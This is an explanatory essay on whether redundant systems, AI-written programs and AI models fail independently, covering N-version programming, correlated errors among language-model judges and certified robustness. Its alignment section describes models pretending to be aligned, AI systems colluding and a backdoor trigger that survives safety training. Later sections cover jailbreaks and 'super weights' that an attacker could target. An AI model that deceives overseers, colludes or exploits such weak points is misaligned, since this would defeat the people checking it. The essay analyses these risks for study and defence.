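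P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied here because B's design, and therefore whether it contains a fault, is the same for every demand. A hard demand can make B more likely to fail, but not more likely to contain a fault. Once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, they fail together on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Testing that claim directly would take 300,000 failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence, whereas testing A alone takes 3,000. The evidence about B comes from its simplicity, analysis and perhaps proof.

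The bound is an average over all the backups that the same process might have produced. Out of 100 such backups, 99 would never fail, and one might fail whenever A did. A power station with that backup would gain no protection from it, and its owners would not know this.

### Where the conditions are hard to meet

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about one may also apply to the other. Suppose there is an even chance that the designers misunderstood the reactor. If they understood it, p_A is 1 in 10,000 and p_B is 1 in 1,000. If they did not, both are 19 times as high. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and their product is 1 in 100,000, but the average of the products is about 1.8 in 100,000.

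Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both systems, such as a wrong requirement or a shared sensor. They assume that if such a fault exists, both systems always fail:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other figures as before, the result is about 2 in 100,000. They regard this as a cautious but credible claim for a well-designed system. Improving the two systems further would soon make little difference. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for claims about common-cause failures, however good the evidence looks.

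There is also no established way to put a number on p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for systems with strong evidence behind them, but acknowledge that nobody has experience making such estimates. If B fails even one final test, it is certainly imperfect, and the designers must replace it entirely. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, stresses that the original bound applies only if B is simple enough to be possibly perfect, so it does not cover two complex programs, even if different teams wrote them.

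The argument works best for equipment with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. An aircraft in flight has to keep its controls working, so its designers can instead have a simple monitor watch a complex system and raise an alarm so that something else can take over. Aviation guidelines suggest that a Level C system and a Level A monitor can together qualify for Level A.

But a monitor can also raise a false alarm, and a reliable main system does not protect against that. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor checking data from one of the aircraft's electronic systems treated any roll that fast as a sign of a fault. It triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while during the recovery. By Littlewood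 and Rushby's definition, the monitor had not failed, because it did what its designers had specified.

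## Whether AI-written programs and AI models fail independently

The oldest practical objection to N-version programming was that few projects could afford three versions of one program. That objection has largely gone, because a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and correct code on its own, can now produce an extra version for very little money. But the versions may still fail together. Students at two universities made the same mistakes in 1986, and AI models that learned from much the same text may have even more in common than those students did.

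### The interceptor specification forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They ran 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Each of these 69 configurations received the 1986 specification, 15 sample inputs with answers and the function for comparing numbers to six digits, but no suggested algorithm.

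As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and 48 of the 69 attempts succeeded. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

The 48 versions then ran on the same million random inputs, and 27 never failed. The average was 387 failures per version, compared with 702 for the students' programs. One version failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of the total for all 48.

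Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The difference gives a z of 29.2, far beyond the threshold for rejecting independence. Changing the programming language hardly helped. Within each of the three languages, at least two versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 24 expected by chance for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

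In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two versions came from different agent systems.

### The wrong circle

Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

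The two circles differ only when the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. The smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter and the third point inside it, and the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this error reports that they do not.

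Flat triangles are common, so it is a little surprising that the error showed on so few inputs. Error masking is probably part of the reason. The condition is met if any suitable set of three points does not fit, so a wrong result for one set makes no difference if the points in another set really are too far apart.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems generous to the agents, because "fits inside a circle" is a clear requirement and most versions met it. But the specification was ambiguous about angles. Some programs from one Gemini model measured an angle from the other side, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but matters when the program compares only six digits. Four students had the same problem with cosines.

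### What voting removed and what it left

There are 17,296 ways to choose three of the 48 versions. The researchers worked out how often each group's majority would have been wrong.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures in a million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| 95 per cent failed no more than | 429 times | 419 times |
| 99 per cent failed no more than | 6,004 times | 419 times |
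| Worst | 10,469 failures | 419 failures |

The number 419 in the right-hand column suggests what happened. Suppose that 18 of the 48 versions made the circle error and therefore failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on all 419 if it contains at least two of the 18. The number of such groups is

(153 pairs × 30 other versions) + 816 groups with three of the 18 = 5,406

and the average over all groups is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or 131 failures. This is an inference from the published totals, but it fits them very closely. If one further pair of versions shared 10 other inputs, the total would be 429 coincident failures, and 11,844 groups would never fail, which are exactly the published figures.

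On this reading, the shared error caused 157 of an average version's 387 failures, and errors unique to one version caused nearly all of the other 230. Voting eliminated the 230, because no other version had those errors, but only reduced the 157 to 131. The program with 10,469 failures did no harm in a group with two sound versions, but when it was grouped with a version that had the circle error, the group still failed 419 times.

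On the 419 inputs, Eckhardt and Lee's θ, the share of versions that fail on a given input, is 18/48, or 37.5 per cent. Because that is below half, larger voting groups fail less often, though the improvement is slow at first. The average number of failures would fall from 131 with groups of three to about 111 with groups of five. A vote among all 48 versions would never have failed, because the 27 versions without a failure are a majority.

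By one measure, the agents' programs were more likely to fail together than the students' programs from 1986. When one of the students' programs failed, a second chosen at random also failed about 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 15 per cent for the agents' programs. Voting made the students' programs 19 times as reliable on average, but the agents' programs only three times as reliable. If failures had been independent, voting could have improved reliability more than a thousandfold.

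Ron and colleagues consider their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. They are right that it is useful, but more testing would have protected against this fault with less effort. A program with the circle error has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests and only a 1.5 per cent chance of passing 10,000. Testing on that scale needs a trusted source of right answers, which the researchers had and many projects do not. A project without one could still run dozens of cheap versions side by side before release and investigate every disagreement. The versions would have split roughly 30 to 18 on the circle inputs, which would have led an engineer straight to the fault.

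The experiment covers one specification and one program per configuration. The specification has been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included earlier solutions, including wrong ones.

### Two hundred and twenty-four contest problems

A larger study gives some idea of how far the result generalises. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. With three styles of prompt and five samples of each combination, this produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41 per cent that failed three basic tests. About two-thirds of the rest passed every test.

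Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the actual gain was less than half as large.

| How the researchers chose the programs | Share of the possible gain, groups of three | Share of the possible gain, groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
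| One model wrote every program | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| One language | 37% | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% | 44% |

Using different models mattered most, and using different languages helped somewhat. Different prompts made very little difference, even one that asked for an unconventional solution.

Groups of five drawn from the best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain, much more than the average. But no pair was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98. Hatton's advice to prefer several versions to one good one would have been wrong here, at least for anyone who knew in advance which model was the good one.

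Programs that failed in different ways sometimes shared the same mistake. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs that the researchers examined failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, without checking where the values lay. In another problem, many programs repeated a step K times when a single calculation would have been enough, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

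The programs' failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Ordinary tests are likely to miss such cases, which is where voting is supposed to help most.

Nogueira and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and their contest problems are short and precisely worded. They consider these a best case for independence, since real projects also have ambiguous requirements that every version might misread in the same way.

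The same difficulty arises in the process that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers, in which AI models write software, protect it and test it. If the models share a blind spot, the first introduces a flaw, the second overlooks it, and the third never writes a test that would reveal it, so the three stages offer little more protection against that flaw than one.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

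Many organisations now also want AI models to check one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guesses among them would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses among the wrong answers.

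Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. This makes it harder to build a reliable panel by choosing the best available models.

It also distorts grading. When one model grades another's work without an answer key, it accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models related to the judge, and underestimated models better than themselves, because a judge rejects right answers that it mistakes for wrong ones.

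Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, so raw agreement is poor evidence that models are similar. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

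Nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models on 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67 per cent. When multiple-choice versions of the questions were scored against an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent.

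Correlated failures can affect people outside the system. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. The simulation therefore does not show how many of the 20 per cent deserved an interview.

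### How many independent models a group is worth

Researchers often sum up such results as an effective number of independent models. The average of N independent estimates has a variance N times smaller than that of one estimate. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only by a factor of

N_effective = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to an artificial betting market. Ten copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each started with 100 dollars and bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy.

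Adding copies cannot solve this, because the effective number never rises above 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 10 models are worth | 40 models are worth | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When the researchers ran markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of the same model, accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Giving ten copies of the same model different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, helped almost as much as using different families.

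The copies also became more alike during the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one pair of open models with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a pair with 70 billion. Begin and colleagues used questions designed around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors look more common than they would be elsewhere.

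Other panels fall between these cases. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt or training seed did not account for the shared errors.

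A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3 per cent of questions correctly compared with 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same option and could outvote the rest.

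The formula can also make rare failures look less likely than they are. In the 1986 figures, the correlation between the failures of two interceptor programs averaged about 0.018, so the formula counts three programs as 2.9 independent ones. Yet their majority vote failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces ordinary error. An engineer concerned with one failure in a million needs to know how often the versions fail together, and even a small correlation can account for most of those joint failures.

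### Repeating a run and collecting new data

Averaging repeated runs of a model easily removes the variation between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this with rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Repeated runs of one model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer, but the average itself was wrong. Different models were wrong about the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the method. Pooling 15 models did not reduce this bias at all, although it would have fallen almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent.

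A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because every model that gave the right answer would appear to make the same error. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the questions, and removing those questions changed the shared error only slightly.

In a theoretical analysis, *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two causes of shared errors. An error may come from chance events during training, and training again on the same data can then help. It may also come from the data. Suppose one example in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and five firms train their models on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that the data include no examples from the group, leaving all five models without evidence about it. If each firm collected its own 1,000 examples, the chance that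 all five missed the group would be 0.7 per cent.

This proof is about simple learning problems, but it suggests a plausible reason why language models from competing companies overlook the same things. They all learn from the public internet, and no company can collect an independent substitute for it.

### Whether the models agree too much

All these findings come from comparing the agreement between models with an expected level, and the choice of that level can change the conclusion. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the excess agreement can nearly disappear when the calculation allows for how hard each question is. The paper criticises the baseline used in the 2025 leaderboard study, which Garg also worked on.

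Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about programs also applies to AI models. If some questions are harder than others, two models will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they share nothing but the questions.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability. The correlations found using Kim's and Goel's baselines became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so no purely statistical test can settle whether models fail independently.

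The correction for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models. Analysts infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared unrelated. As the researchers added models from other companies, the similarity reappeared, because some of the added models could answer the questions that had looked hard.

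They therefore leave open whether the models on the first leaderboard are too alike, since nearly all come from similar commercial developers. On the second, which has a wider range of open models, they conclude that some excess similarity is real because the models cluster by origin. They recommend that researchers choose a varied set of models, justify their baseline and check whether the conclusion holds with a different baseline.

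However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and did not think that difficulty explained their results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the answers of a group of frontier models had a correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, and that this fell only to 0.84 after adjustment for each task's average.

This objection applies most strongly to forecasting studies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. He found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for people. But he defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads would make identical errors on every toss, giving a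 correlation of 1. Part of the 0.77 must therefore come from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed.

Most of this dispute does not matter to someone who only wants to know how reliable a panel is, because a wrong vote is wrong whether the cause was shared training or a hard question. The cause matters when someone has to decide what to do about the errors. If the models fail together because of their shared training, a person or a differently trained model may catch what they miss. If the question is hard for everybody, another checker will not help much, and it may be better to simplify the task or leave the question unanswered.

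### Whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions

Developers increasingly describe their techniques for keeping AI models from causing harm as layers, each of which might stop what another lets through. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the benefit of layering depends on how independently the techniques fail. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 0.1.

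One shared weakness sets a lower limit on the probability that all ten techniques fail together, as Littlewood and Rushby's term C does for a reactor's shutdown systems. If some condition that defeats all ten has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the probability that they fail together is at least 1 per cent, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

Nobody can run a million random inputs through a set of alignment techniques and count the joint failures. Dung and Mai instead take seven techniques and seven conditions and argue, case by case, whether each condition could make each technique fail. Four of the techniques work as follows:

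- Training on human feedback rewards answers that people prefer.
- Training on AI feedback replaces many of those people with a model that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to teach a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

The fifth, representation engineering, finds the internal activity that corresponds to something like dishonesty and changes it. The table gives their verdicts on these five for six of the conditions.

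| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| The model learns early to pretend to be aligned | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| AI systems collude | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Narrow training on something bad spreads to general bad behaviour | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
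| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Here "fails" means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions. The first three techniques are very similar, since all of them adjust a trained model according to somebody's judgement of its answers. They are also the cheapest, so they are the least exposed to the seventh condition, which is that developers will not accept the cost of safety.

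The two remaining proposals have fewer weaknesses on paper but would cost far more. Scientist AI is a plan for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results. Dung and Mai describe iterated amplification as exposed to deception and collusion in their text but mark it as safe from both in their summary table, which suggests that such judgements are provisional.

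The analysis is presented as exploratory and does not estimate any probabilities. A column of identical verdicts does not show how likely each condition is. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, outside testing and restrictions on what a model may do. Developers would normally count these among the layers, and they may fail for quite different reasons.

The calculation that assumes independence may be even more optimistic than this table suggests. Two shutdown systems in a power station are separate machines, but alignment techniques applied to one model all adjust the same network, so a tendency that survives one technique is still there when the next begins. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. The researchers then trained it with human feedback, on good examples and against attacks,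 and the trigger still worked.

Much like Littlewood and Miller, who argued for forcing diversity, Dung and Mai would often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering. Together these cover five of the six conditions in the table, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Of the seven techniques they examined, only Scientist AI covers the last condition, because it does not rely on a model's good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

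## Whether a trained model has a margin

Voting gives limited protection when the models make the same mistakes, so it would help if each model had its own margin. There is some reason to hope for this, because the usual objections to margins in software look weaker for neural networks. Those objections are that a program has no strength to increase and that a small error can have an effect of any size.

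A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. Between layers, it applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The multipliers are called weights, and no programmer chooses them. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers can add weights much as a builder adds steel. The outputs also generally change continuously with the input numbers, which is the property Parnas found missing from ordinary programs.

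A system built on a trained model usually acts on whichever option scores highest, so its action can change suddenly. If an image classifier gives "stop sign" a score of 0.51 and "speed limit" 0.49, a tiny change to the image can reverse the answer. Language models choose among words with similar scores, and one different word early in a reply can change the rest of it.

Whether a model has a margin also depends on what the margin is meant to protect against. Someone may alter the input, some of the weights may be damaged, the model may be used in a situation unlike anything in its training data, or the developers may have trained it to do the wrong thing. A margin against one of these problems may be useless against the others.

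### The distance to a different answer

A classifier's margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point at which the answer changes. It is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero:

margin = |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −10, the input (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. Dividing this score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives a margin of 2, so no change to the input shorter than 2 can alter the answer. If the designers expect disturbances of at most 0.5, the factor of safety is 4.

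This margin measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that a classifier with a wide margin can still make errors if its boundary lies at a large angle to the true one, because an input can then cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the true boundary.

### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose a linear model takes 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small greyscale picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The square root in the formula is then 1, so the margin equals the score. A picture with a score of 0.9, for example, has a margin of 0.9.

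Suppose someone subtracts 0.01 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every input with a negative one. Since each weight is 0.01 in size, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, 10,000 such changes lower it by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. This flips the answer, although no point in the picture has changed by more than 1 per cent of the brightness range.

If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01. An engineer who tested the model with random noise would therefore calculate a factor of safety of 90, although the factor is 0.9 against someone who knows the weights.

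An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains them with simple arithmetic. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by ε × m × n, so the possible movement grows with the number of inputs even when each change is too small to see. The researchers got GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to change its label for a photograph by altering the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A much larger change, a quarter of the brightness range, made another network misread 89.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. Its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 97.6 per cent, so its scores did not indicate that anything was wrong.

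The linear explanation may not be the main one for deep networks. It assumes that they are nearly linear in the directions that attacks take, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they bend unusually often in those directions. The 10,000-input model still shows that a smooth function with small weights can be fragile.

Adding weights strengthened the digit reader only when it was also trained on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600, the network's error rate on ordinary digits rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.14 per cent. Training the larger network on adversarial examples as well lowered that rate to about 0.78 per cent, and errors on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. A second network would not be a reliable backup either, since the same altered image often misleads models with different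 designs and training data.

### A proven radius

Stronger attacks have broken many of the proposed defences against adversarial examples. A certified radius avoids that problem because it is a proven distance around an input within which the model's answer cannot change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the tightest possible guarantee for randomized smoothing, one method of finding such a radius.

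The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the same function as in the formula for the floor beam, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Φ⁻¹(0.99), for example, is 2.33, because 99 per cent of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

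R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on one side, a flat boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, away. The beam's designers started with a known distance to failure and calculated how often random variation would exceed it. The researchers work in the other direction, measuring how often noise crosses the boundary and calculating the distance from that. Because they add the noise themselves, they know it follows a bell curve, which engineers rarely know about a load.

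The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But it covers only the vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network's answer to the original image.

A radius of 1.16 is also smaller than it may seem. A colour image of 224 by 224 points has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.16 / √150,528, or 0.003, which is about three-quarters of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An image file on that scale stores only whole levels, and changing every value by one level gives a length of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. Moving the camera slightly would usually change the image by far more.

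Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column gives the share of photographs for which the answer was right and certain to stay right under any change within the radius.

| Radius | Correct without any alteration | Correct and certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

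The larger radii need more noise, which hides the details that distinguish one category from another. Increasing the margin this way therefore makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, whereas thickening a beam doesn't make it worse at carrying its usual load.

Later work has reduced this loss of accuracy by using a second network to remove most of the noise before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images still differ from real ones in ways that cause the classifier to make errors. They trained the classifier on the worst of these distortions and reported the best certified accuracy so far on three standard tests, including ImageNet. The loss is still large, however. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that a classifier was right on 88.6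 per cent of ordinary photographs, while a smoothed version was right on 70, 60 and 48 per cent at three settings.

The most striking recent results use a measure of distance that adds up the changes to all the input values. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 3, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier method. Spread evenly over one of these photographs, a total change of 3 is a quarter of a brightness level per value. The new method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, so the guarantee is presumably only as good as that approximation.

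Certification is also slow. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), it requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. At one second per answer, a large model would take about 28 hours to process 100,000 copies.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers who certify language models count changed characters or words, because they can't add a small amount of bell-curve noise to a word. They usually aim to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. SmoothLLM, the first method with a formal guarantee, makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because a jailbreak's success rate falls gradually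 as more characters change, and proposed a guarantee that allows for some probability that the jailbreak still works.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide words in a prompt instead of altering them. The model classifies many versions of the prompt, each with a different random selection of words visible, and the most common result is used. A changed word can affect only the results for versions in which it is visible.

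Suppose a prompt has 100 words, each version shows 10 of them, and 99 per cent of the versions lead to a refusal. If an attacker changes 6 words, about 48 per cent of the versions will include at least one changed word. Even if all of those switched to compliance, at least 51 per cent would still lead to a refusal, so the majority verdict would not change. With 7 changed words, 53 per cent of the versions would include at least one, and the guarantee would fail. Showing 50 words in each version would make the prompt much easier to judge, but a single changed word would appear in half the versions, so there would be no guarantee against even one change.

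Cheng and colleagues' published condition for a valid certificate is looser than this argument allows. Suppose each version contains 99 of the 100 words and the model always refuses. Their formula certifies the model against one changed word, although 99 per cent of the versions contain that word and could all stop refusing. Their experimental results do not depend on the formula. On Llama-3, a widely used open model, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent.

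Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only a few substitutions. It does not cover the same harmful request made in entirely different words, and it assumes that attackers cannot change the developer's instructions to the model.

### Damage to the weights

Large networks can lose many of their weights without much effect, whereas few bridges would survive losing a third of their steel. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier research which found that developers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining it.

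However, those were the smallest weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single well-chosen weight can leave a model unable to write sensible text. They report that Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, depends on one such "super weight". Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, made the model only slightly worse.

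Super weights are usually in an early layer, where they produce one very large number that later layers pass along. This number lowers the scores of common words such as "the". Without it, those scores rise sharply and words that carry meaning become less likely.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the locations of super weights, and all five collapsed. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. In OLMo-7B, it rose from about 10 to 42,000. Removing the largest weights from five other models did no measurable harm, but a super weight need not be the largest, so those models may have super weights that nobody has found.

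Other models have comparable weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a model that produces repetitive text after losing three of its 6,144 separate blocks, called experts. Qin (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, reports that switching off 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's ability to use language. But in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the dominant channel (one position in the lists of numbers that pass between layers) ruined LLaDA-8B but only slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

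A trained model therefore has a large margin against some kinds of damage and almost none against others. One random error among Llama-7B's weights has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting the super weight, but an attacker who can change the weights needs to find only that one. A developer who knows where the super weights are can easily guard against this by keeping spare copies, which take almost no storage because there are only a handful of them.

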